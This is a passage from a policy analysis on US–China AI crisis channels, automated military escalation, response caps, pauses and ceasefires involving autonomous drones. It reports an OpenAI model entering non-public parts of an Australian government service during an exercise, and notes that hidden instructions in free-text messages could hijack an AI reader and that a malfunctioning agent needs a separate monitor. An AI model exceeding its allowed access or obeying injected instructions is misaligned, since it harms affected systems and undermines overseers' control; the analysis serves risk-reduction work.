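| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
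| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The difference in names may not mean much. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and the White House says the two leaders agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese text kept "AI". The wording would matter if one side later argued that "SI" covered only the most advanced models. The Chinese version of the agreement might then cover an older automatic weapon that fired by mistake, while the American version might not.

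The two texts agree closely on the channel, mainly because both give little detail about it. Each includes a promise to establish it but no opening date. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same outline in a few sentences.

The governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communication. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's foreign ministry said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on strengthening this communication and preventing crises between their armed forces. Chinese state television said the militaries would sign it "as soon as possible", Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026) reports.

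### What happened in November

The US and Chinese armed forces moved first, holding the fourth meeting of their Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson described an "in-depth exchange of views" on avoiding miscalculation but did not mention a signed memorandum.

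On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American description of the AI arrangements, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. China's public summary of the September agreement does not mention testing.

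Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

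Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A cyber-defence program that disables a foreign server might break the broader rule but not the narrower one. Neither leader's reported remarks settled how the incident channel would work.

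It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue planned for November took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that when a journalist asked in October when it would be held and who would attend, China's foreign ministry referred the question to unnamed "competent authorities". On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. Officials may have counted their discussions in Shenzhen as the November exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will have another chance to announce details.

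### Who would staff the channel and what they would report

Public statements do not answer either question, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also do not explain what a government should do after it receives an alert.

Who staffs the channel would affect what it can do. Bessent runs the Treasury, and the first AI talks took place alongside trade negotiations. Treasury officials could pass on a warning about a commercial model, but they do not command the forces that might respond to an attack. Military officers could reach those forces faster but might know nothing about a private company's failed test. If the AI channel and the military memorandum produce two separate offices, an AI agent that enters a naval network will concern both, so each government needs to decide in advance which office will call the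 other country.

Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. That works for a model an American company runs on its own computers, but it is less clear which government should report an incident involving one of the many models anyone can download. If an American firm's agent ran on China's Qwen model and broke into a hospital's computers in a third country, each government could say the other should report it.

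A government can only report an incident it knows about. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion, tell the US government and help it describe what had happened before US officials could warn China.

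*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, gives the clearest list of open questions: which incidents governments must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if one of them fails to do so. It argues that China and the United States first need to agree on what counts as a major risk. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche makes a similar criticism in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Without shared criteria for giving notice or a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

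A low reporting threshold would produce too many alerts. If companies reported every agent that briefly left its test environment, duty officers might stop reading the alerts carefully. But a high threshold would exclude small intrusions that look alarming to the victim. Basing the rule on the target may work better. For example, a government could report any unauthorised entry by one of its AI systems into the other government's military, power or financial networks, however little damage it did.

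Reporting also carries risks, since an alert might reveal a weakness in a model or show that a country was operating an agent in secret. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that give away nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could slow the work. Small exchanges would let each side find out whether the other misuses what it learns before either has to report something embarrassing.

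### What a call can do in a cyber exchange

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes the plan, which came out of a dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack. A hotline would let a government tell its rival that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Jiang also proposes limits on what AI may do to nuclear systems and critical infrastructure.

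The timeline below shows where a call could help. The incident and its timings are invented.

| Time | What happens | What a call could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A's AI agent follows an intruder into a server that belongs to B's navy | Nothing |
| 5 seconds | B's software blocks the agent and disables the network it came from | Nothing |
| 30 seconds | A's software treats this as an attack and shuts down a control system at one of B's ports | Nothing |
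| 2 minutes | Both sides' software isolates the damaged networks and the exchange stops | Nothing |
| 15 minutes | Duty officers on both sides see the damage | Disown the attack |
| 1 hour | B's commanders ask to strike the base that they think launched it | Persuade B to wait |
| 2 days | A's engineers find the agent's records | Explain what went wrong |

The automated exchange is over before anyone can pick up the phone. If it had not stopped by itself, a call after 15 minutes would have come far too late. In the earlier model of two sides with response factors of 1.1, a disturbance that passed back and forth every ten seconds would have grown more than 5,000-fold in that time.

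The call can still prevent the missile strike, which would do far more harm than the loss of a server. But A's officer should be careful about calling the attack an accident after only 15 minutes, when A may know only that its leaders gave no order. If A blames a malfunction and its engineers later find that an officer exceeded instructions, B will have less reason to believe the next call. The officer could say instead that the cause is still under investigation, which is less reassuring but more likely to remain true.

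A can make its message more believable by promising something that B can check. Suppose A says it will shut the agent down within ten minutes, and no more attacks follow. If the attacks would stop this way 95 percent of the time when A was innocent and 30 percent when A was guilty, B's estimate that A ordered the attack would fall from 50 percent to 24 percent, compared with 47 percent in the earlier example, where A only claimed a malfunction. B's estimate should not fall to zero, since a guilty government might stop because it had already got what it wanted.

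B can also use the line to say what it will do next. It might promise to keep its missiles in place for six hours if A shares an initial report by then. That would give A's engineers a deadline and B's leaders a reason to refuse their commanders' request. But a hostile A could use those six hours to prepare a second attack, so B would probably still disperse its ships and strengthen its defences. Telling A about these steps would help, because A's software might otherwise classify them as preparations to strike.

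### Keeping a line open during an attack

A cyber exchange could damage the networks that hotlines depend on. The original Washington–Moscow cable was vulnerable to accidents even in peacetime, and a Finnish farmer reportedly once cut it with a plough. The two countries later added satellite links.

IST's CATALINK project aims to prevent conflicts from starting or growing by building "a resilient global communications system". Unlike a bilateral hotline, it could connect several countries. IST has proposed open-source technology, which each government could inspect for hidden flaws rather than trust equipment from a rival. A shared system would also help if an incident involved three countries, such as an attack by A on B through a hijacked server in C, because separate hotlines would require a line between each pair of governments.

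A flaw in the shared system's software could affect every member at once, and governments would have to agree on who maintains it. CATALINK could not have prevented the failures in 2022 and 2023, when Beijing chose not to talk. It is most useful to rivals that want to talk but have lost their normal connections.

### Messages written in advance or sent by machines

Standard forms could save officials some of the time they now spend drafting and translating messages. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 countries including the United States and China adopted in 2014, similarly gives naval ships short standard signals for explaining what they are doing. A form for AI incidents might contain a reference number, the affected network, the time the activity began, whether it had stopped, its suspected cause and the time of the next update. An officer could complete it in a minute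 or two, and each side would see it in its own language.

The two sides would have to agree on what each entry meant. Jiang raises this problem with "meaningful human control", which both countries could endorse while allowing their machines very different amounts of freedom. "Unauthorised" could be just as ambiguous, meaning either that nobody approved the particular attack or that nobody approved using the agent at all. A form also needs an entry for "unknown", or officers will feel pressure to pick a cause before they have evidence for one.

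Even a one-minute form is too slow for an exchange that lasts seconds. The systems themselves could send messages instead. If A's software detected that its agent had entered the wrong network, it could send a signed code meaning "stopping, not ordered", and B's software could reduce its response. Suppose both sides have response factors of 1.1 and the code lowers B's to 0.8. The product of the two factors falls from 1.21 to 0.88, so the exchange would die down instead of growing.

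Machines already coordinate this way in aviation. When two airliners are about to collide, their onboard systems exchange signals and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. But both airlines want to avoid a crash, whereas a military might want to defeat its rival. An attacker could break into B's network and then send the "stopping" code to delay B's response. A third party that stole A's digital keys could also send the code.

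B can limit the damage from a false code by restricting what the code does. On receiving a code, B's software could stop any retaliation but keep blocking the intruder and repairing the network, so an attacker would gain little by lying. The software could also accept only one code per incident before handing the decision to a duty officer.

An AI agent that has malfunctioned can't be relied on to report whether it has stopped. A separate monitor, preferably one that can cut the agent's connection, should send that report. Messages should use fixed codes rather than free text, because an attacker could hide instructions in text that the other side's AI model reads, and the incident could then spread through the channel meant to contain it.

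Machine messages may also conflict with human ones. In July 2002, two aircraft approached each other over southern Germany. Their onboard systems told a Russian airliner to climb and a cargo plane to descend, but an air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. The crew followed the controller, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Two militaries could face the same confusion if one side's software reported that it was stopping an action no one had ordered, while an officer on the hotline said that side was still investigating. The two militaries would need to agree beforehand which message the receiving side should act on.

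## Limits and pauses agreed in advance

Two automated systems can finish an exchange before anyone uses a hotline, so governments have to build restraint into their software and standing orders in advance. They could limit where, how long and how often a system may fight, cap the force it may use in reply, require human approval at certain thresholds, or make it pause automatically. A government can adopt any of these measures alone or agree on them with a rival. So far, the countries with the most advanced military AI have agreed on very little.

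### Limits on area, duration and number of engagements

Under the *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states should limit the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, where and for how long it may operate, and how many engagements it may carry out on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, and people should be able to switch it off in time.

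Limits on area and targets reduce the number of other systems an incident can reach, which is *n* in the earlier model of a cascade. Limits on engagements cap the damage. If 50 drones may each attack two targets before someone has to renew their authority, they can carry out at most 100 attacks, as long as the software that enforces the limit works. Time limits matter because information goes out of date. A drone launched at noon against warships in a strait may find a neutral convoy there at six.

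All these limits can fail. An enemy could use false navigation signals to lure a drone out of its area. A limit of two attacks per drone does little if a commander launches 5,000 drones, and an attack on one early-warning radar may be more dangerous than attacks on 50 supply lorries. Busy commanders may also renew expired authority out of habit.

A limit on each weapon must therefore be paired with a limit on the whole force. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) borrows such a limit, called containment, from nuclear command. Containment restricts how much of the force any one point in the network can reach and avoids any single weakness common to the whole force.

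### Caps on automatic responses

A cap limits how much force software may use in reply without human approval. In the earlier model of action and reaction, two sides with response factors of 1.1 escalated without limit. The table shows what happens after 30 rounds if one or both sides cap their responses at a level of 5.

| | A's level | B's level |
|---|---|---|
| No caps | 164.5 | 164.5 |
| Only A has a cap | 5 | 6.5 |
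| Both have a cap | 5 | 5 |

A's cap stops the spiral even if B has none, because B's software never reacts to more than 5. But B uses 30 percent more force than A in each round, and if it answered every move with three times as much, it would settle at 16. If B is attacking deliberately instead of reacting, A's cap will not stop it.

A cap on each round does not limit the total. With both sides capped at 5, each side's activity still adds up to about 141 over 30 rounds, or five minutes at ten seconds a round. A budget for the whole incident would limit the total. With a budget of 50, the software would have to stop and ask a person in round 12, after about two minutes.

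Caps can also fail if each system has its own, since ten systems capped at 5 can together reach 50. The software may count the wrong thing, for example by treating a missile aimed at a patrol boat like one aimed at a capital city. An enemy that learns the cap can plan an attack knowing the reply will be weak. For these reasons, a cap should apply only to strikes on the other side. Interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles can be exempt because they give the opponent little to react to.

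### Human approval at a threshold

Software could act freely up to a set threshold, such as the first shot at a crewed ship or the first attack on another country's territory, and need a person's approval to go further. According to The Forge, the strategists Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke thought wars stayed limited because both sides avoided crossing certain unspoken lines. Smoke described these lines as discrete, objective and understood by both sides. "No attacks on crewed aircraft" fits that description much better than "respond proportionately".

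Some evidence suggests that the line between crewed and uncrewed forces already works this way. In wargames and surveys by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, cited in The Forge, the loss of a drone led to less aggressive retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft.

Requiring officers to approve each reply slows an exchange even if they approve everything. In the earlier example, with a reply every ten seconds, a disturbance doubled in about 73 seconds. If A's officers take five minutes over each reply while B's software still takes ten seconds, doubling takes about 19 minutes. A can therefore slow the exchange on its own, provided B's software fires only in reply.

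The weak point is that software usually determines whether the fighting has reached the threshold for requiring approval. If it mislabels a crewed ship as a drone, it will not request approval.

People can also stop paying attention. The Forge points out that automation turns operators into monitors, who are worse at catching rare errors. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were busy with a faulty indicator light and did not notice that the autopilot had begun a slow descent. The plane crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 101 people.

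Too many requests at once could overwhelm even an attentive officer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Stanislav Petrov had one alarm to weigh in 1983, and asks what he would have done with dozens of high-confidence alerts. If 30 requests arrive in a minute and an officer can check two, the rule must cover the other 28. Refusing unanswered requests by default keeps the limit in place but could lead to the loss of ships, while approving them by default removes the limit when the fighting is fastest.

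Requiring two people to approve the most serious steps would guard against one person's mistake or illegal order. Torges warns that commanders, who usually have to agree to such rules, often resist them because they limit their own power.

### Automatic pauses and who would trigger them

An automatic pause stops a system's attacks for a set time when activity passes a threshold, such as ten shots in a minute. This interrupts the cycle of the two sides' systems reacting to each other and gives people time to check what is happening. In the 2010 flash crash, an exchange paused trading, but nobody has that authority over two opposing armed forces, so each side has to stop its own systems.

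Rivals could pause at the same time by agreeing on a trigger that both can observe. The loss of a ship would be a good trigger, because both sides would probably know about it. A count of shots would be worse, because the two sides might count differently. If the trigger were ten shots, and one side counted eleven while the other counted nine, only the first would pause.

A might still gain by pausing alone. Suppose both sides in the model have reached a level of 57 after 20 rounds, and A stops firing for two rounds. B's software sends one last reply of 64, then drops to 1 because there is no fire to answer. But if neither side changes its rules, the exchange will be back at 57 about three minutes after A resumes. A has to use that time to change its own settings or contact B.

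The choice depends on whether B is reacting or attacking deliberately. Let q be the chance that B's fire is only a reaction, S the harm that ending the exchange would prevent, and C the extra loss to A if B keeps attacking. Pausing alone does less harm on average if

q × S > (1 − q) × C

If q is 20 percent, pausing is worthwhile when the harm it could prevent is more than four times the extra loss. A war would usually be more than four times as bad as losing two ships. A can reduce C by moving its forces away and continuing to shoot down incoming missiles. A also learns from the pause, because if B's attacks stop within seconds, B's software was probably reacting.

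In the worst failure, an enemy would set off the pause on purpose, perhaps with cheap decoys, and then attack. Commanders who fear this will want a short pause and a high threshold for triggering it, so the pause may come too late to prevent serious damage.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The best precedent for agreed limits comes from navies. American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other in the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

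In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their ships had to keep well clear of each other and could not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side in mock attacks. Each navy had to use agreed signals and give several days' warning of dangerous activities at sea. Officers from both sides met every year to discuss incidents. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or weapons, and it needed no inspectors because a captain could see whether the other ship kept its distance.

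The agreement could not stop deliberate confrontations. In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says the agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

Michael Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" on the same model. Countries would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy and notify each other to keep accidents from escalating. The agreement could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

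A 2023 collision over the Black Sea shows why drones need such rules. A Russian fighter hit an American Reaper drone while trying to dump fuel on its sensors. The Forge argues that Russian commanders probably took the risk because no American lives were at stake. Losing a drone may provoke less retaliation, as Lin-Greenberg found, but the weaker response also gives the other side less reason to be careful.

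The comparison with 1972 fails in one important way, because a captain can see where a gun is pointing but not whether a person or a program controls it. Horowitz accepts that autonomy is not directly observable and expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. Governments could avoid part of this problem by applying the rules to every uncrewed ship and aircraft, whatever its software can do.

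### Pledges on military AI and nuclear weapons

The broadest existing pledge is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Horowitz, who was then working at the Pentagon, counts 60 countries as endorsers. The declaration calls on them to test military AI, define its uses clearly and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It is voluntary, and China and Russia have not endorsed it, so it does little to restrain the rivals the United States is most likely to face in a crisis.

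The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* says the declaration also recommends a human in the loop for all nuclear decisions. That recommendation appeared in the first version, in February 2023, but not in the final text that November.

China did accept a narrower pledge in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

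The word "informing" matters because it covers the warnings and advice that come before a decision. The Biden–Xi statement would let one AI system raise a false alarm and another recommend a launch, as long as a person gave the order. Even the Soviet Perimeter system might have complied, since an official in a bunker made the final choice. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by The Jerusalem Post, called the statement an important point of agreement but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

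Horowitz suggests that more countries could promise to keep nuclear launches under human control, which would restrict automatic "dead hand" systems. But countries that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike are the most tempted by such systems, so they would have the least reason to make this promise.

There is still a reasonable case for starting with nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the institute Horowitz directs, argues that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other agreements in either field. Traditional arms control is in poor shape. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and this year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.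 However, Perry World House is only beginning a project to find measures that China and the United States might accept.

### Sisson's and Jiang's red lines

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang, who also proposed the military AI hotline, each suggested limits in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Jerusalem Post, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyber-attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and wants protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

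Sisson's rule would still allow a government to order such an attack. It is meant to prevent attacks that nobody ordered, but the word "start" leaves a gap. An officer might approve an attack on a naval supply network, and the agent might then follow a connection into a nuclear command system. The rule could close this gap by requiring new approval each time an agent enters another network.

A rule that both sides trust could also make a malfunction more dangerous. If B believes that A's software never attacks nuclear command systems by itself, B will assume that A ordered any such attack. A would need a quick way to admit to B that the rule had failed, which is one use for the planned US–China incident channel.

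Jiang's other request is for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and some groundwork for one exists. Experts in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University decided to build parallel American and Chinese glossaries, and Brookings has published the American one as its *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Comparing the two could show where the sides disagree, but they would still have to settle on a shared definition. A practical one would probably have to state what evidence the person sees, how long they have to judge it and whether they can refuse.

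### UN talks and the Manchester Compact

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report setting out possible elements of an agreement. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticized the report for leaving out some of the progress in the talks but called it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting those negotiations at a conference in Geneva in November.

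The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a treaty mandate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to "elaborate" an agreement. Governments put off deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

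The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted it. Three days later, the ICRC (2026) argued for human control at a UN Security Council debate on conflict resolution and technological change.

The experts' definition of an autonomous weapon covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains that earlier drafts referred to components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The new wording may also cover more loosely linked systems, in which different sensors and programs help a weapon at different times. Governments may then be unable to say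 in advance which combinations count as autonomous weapons.

If states accept this reading, they might have to review the legality of a sensor or an analysis program that is not itself a weapon. But the definition would probably leave out a cyber agent that disables a network without killing anyone. It would also exclude decision-support systems like Maven as long as a person orders each strike.

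The talks are mainly about protecting people in war, which calls for different rules from preventing escalation. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Other objects can stop being military targets within hours. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning, for example, may be full of civilians by the afternoon. The experts had dropped this restriction by their July draft. It would protect civilians, but it would still allow attacks on warships and military radars, which are among the attacks most likely to widen a war, so preventing escalation would need further limits.

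Britain has proposed another route, through the G20 group of major economies. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, so the compact could reach countries that have stayed out of the Political Declaration. It is still a proposal, and none of its four topics is specifically military.

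### Why software limits are hard to verify

The main objection to all these agreements is that nobody can tell whether a rival is keeping them. Nuclear arms control relied on things inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods are not yet reliable enough to convince all experts.

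Software is also easy to change. A cap on automatic responses may be a single number in a file, so removing it could be much quicker than rebuilding a banned missile, which takes time and factories. Inspectors could read every line of a drone's code, and an update could remove its limits the next day. They could compute a digital fingerprint of the software and check later that it still matched, but only while they had access to the drone.

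Even an honest government has reasons to keep its limits secret. An enemy that knows what triggers a pause could cause one deliberately. Giving an enemy access to the software could also expose other weaknesses. Horowitz adds that sharing ways to make AI more reliable could make a rival's weapons more effective. Ideally, governments would share something like the locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code, which improve safety without improving the weapon, but Horowitz says it is unclear how that would work for AI.

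Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation more than on agreed limits.

### What governments can check instead

Governments could inspect each other's procedures without seeing any code. A could invite B's officers to an exercise to see whether the system requests approval, how long operators take and what happens when someone cuts the link to headquarters. A could stage a misleading exercise or use different settings in war, but secretly retraining thousands of operators is harder than changing a number in a file.

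Rules about behaviour are easier to check, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement showed. Suppose B's uncrewed ships kept the agreed distance in each of 100 encounters. If those encounters were typical, A could be 95 percent confident that B's ships break the rule less than about 3 percent of the time. This would be good evidence about peacetime patrols, but not about what the ships would do in a war.

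A can see how quickly B returns fire, even if it cannot see whether a person in B's headquarters approved the shot. The two sides could therefore agree that uncrewed forces will not return fire for at least 60 seconds. A reply after two seconds would be an obvious breach. B could still program its software to wait 60 seconds and then fire without human approval, but the delay would slow escalation. With response factors of 1.1, a disturbance would take more than seven minutes to double instead of 73 seconds. Such a rule suits forces that can survive the first shot, such as ships that stay far apart, but not two drone swarms at close range.

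The strongest reply to the objection is that some limits are worth having even if the other side cheats. In the table above, A was far better off with a cap that B did not share than with no caps. A's limits on area and engagements also protect A from malfunctions in its own systems, whatever B does. Torges makes a similar point about containment and using cryptography to confirm that orders are genuine. Commanders have their own reasons to want both, because they prevent anyone else from taking control of the force.

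This reply is weakest where the first blow could decide the war. If a cheating rival could destroy most of A's fleet while A held back for a minute, A would be unwise to rely on a promise it cannot check. Moving the two fleets further apart would help more than a software limit, because each side can see the distance and neither can close it in seconds.

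## Ceasefires and mediation when AI systems are fighting

Before a war, restraint means not attacking, but a ceasefire has to stop forces that already have orders to attack. It works only if a new order reaches all of them, which is hard when some are machines that nobody can contact.

The war in Ukraine comes closest to a real test. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both sides use AI-powered drones and that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that, in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, ten drones cut their own communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without further human input. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim.

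No ceasefire is known to have collapsed because of such a drone, so this example is hypothetical. Countries A and B agree to stop fighting at midnight. At 23:20, A launches a drone to hunt for lorries on one of B's supply roads. At 23:40, B's jamming cuts the drone's radio link. At 00:15, the drone hits a lorry and kills the driver.

### Agreeing what stops at midnight

Whether A has broken the ceasefire depends on whether the agreement bans launches or strikes after midnight. This can confuse the record, as it did when Kyiv announced a truce from midnight at the start of 6 May 2026. Ukraine reported 108 Russian drones, but its count began at 18:00 the evening before, according to Chronicle.lu's *Ukraine Says Russia Violated Ceasefire Initiated by Kyiv* (2026). Russia's count of 53 Ukrainian drones also began that evening, the Associated Press reported, so neither count shows how many attacks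 came after the deadline. Just after midnight, the Russian-installed governor of Crimea announced that a Ukrainian drone had killed five people in Dzhankoi, but had posted about the attack more than 90 minutes earlier.

A clearer agreement would ban all strikes after midnight and set an earlier deadline for launches, based on how long each type of drone can fly. A drone that can stay up for 20 hours would have to take off by 4 a.m. on the last day of fighting.

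Older agreements may not mention such weapons. The Korean armistice of 1953 has no provisions for uncrewed systems, so one side can read it as permitting them and the other as banning them (Bosack 2026, *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems*). In 2018 the two Koreas agreed to keep drones at least 10 km from their boundary line in the west and 15 km in the east, but both have since abandoned that agreement. Bosack, who used to help enforce the armistice for the UN Command, recommends that the parties agree on a list of permitted systems, their tasks and where they may operate before anyone deploys them. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava 2026) offers mediators and monitors options for dealing with drones.

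Cyber operations need ceasefire terms too, but have few precedents. Kemp (2026), in *Enabling Peace*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), notes that a cyber ceasefire is very easy to break and very difficult to monitor. Kemp would probably put it in a separate agreement, so that one rogue hacker could not end the main truce. The two agreements should still refer to each other, because the parties could argue that cyber-attacks were allowed if the main truce did not mention them. AI agents add a further difficulty, because if A has agents inside B's networks, A must recall them as well, and B may ask which networks they had entered.

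### Getting the order to every machine

Software makes part of this step easier. A headquarters can send one message to thousands of connected drones in seconds, and none of them will ignore it out of anger or a wish for revenge, as a human unit might.

A few machines may not receive a ceasefire order and could attack after it takes effect. Suppose one side has 2,000 armed drones in the field and its order reaches 99 percent of them. If each of the other 20 has a 5 percent chance of finding a target before its power runs out, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one attack after the deadline. If the order reached 99.9 percent of the drones, that chance would fall to about 10 percent.

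A drone must also be able to tell a real order from a fake one, since an enemy has reason to send a fake order to stop. Human soldiers face the same problem. The Japanese officer Hiroo Onoda kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War were enemy tricks. He surrendered only when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty. A drone can verify an order much faster by checking its cryptographic signature, but it has to receive the order first.

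In the midnight example, B's own jamming blocked the recall. Both sides would therefore gain from switching off their jammers shortly before the deadline or leaving one frequency clear for recall orders. Kemp similarly proposes reserving a few "green lane" channels for the monitors' drones that neither side may jam.

If A still cannot reach a drone, it could tell B where the drone is searching and agree not to treat shooting it down as a violation. Armies do something similar when they hand over maps of their minefields. The warning would reveal how A uses its drones, but it might save the driver and would give B some evidence that A did not want the attack. A built-in time limit would be simpler, but A would have to set it before the drone took off.

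### Finding violations and deciding whether anyone ordered them

Monitoring means observing whether the parties comply, while verification means checking a particular promise or incident. Both take far more people than any mission is likely to have. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025) puts the conflict line at about 3,300 km. At the staffing levels of past peacekeeping missions, it would need roughly 330,000 peacekeepers, so missions will have to rely heavily on sensors.

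Many sensors find drones by detecting their radio signals. These sensors would miss drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable and autonomous drones that transmit nothing, like those in the reported Chasiv Yar test. Monitors would need radar and cameras to find either kind.

The timing of a ceasefire violation can help monitors judge whether anyone ordered it. Small battery-powered drones usually run out of power within about an hour. An attack 15 minutes after a ceasefire begins could easily come from a drone that missed the recall order, but an attack on the second day probably needed a new launch, unless the drone had been waiting on the ground.

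Russia and Ukraine began a three-day truce brokered by the United States on 9 May. Russia's defence ministry said it destroyed at least 467 Ukrainian drones in the 24 hours to that morning and 57 the next day, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre. If the figures are right, the number destroyed fell by 88 percent, which suggests that most units received an order and obeyed it. The figures do not show whether anyone ordered the remaining flights. Associated Press' *Russia accuses Ukraine of violating U.S.-brokered three-day ceasefire* describes a lull in large-scale attacks, though both sides reported casualties from drones and artillery.

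### Why mediators need parties that can keep promises

A mediator needs each party to be able to stop its forces and to convince the other side that they will stay stopped. Political scientists call the difficulty of convincing the other side the credible commitment problem. Charap and colleagues explain that after a war each side has good reason to fear that the other will rearm during the pause and attack again.

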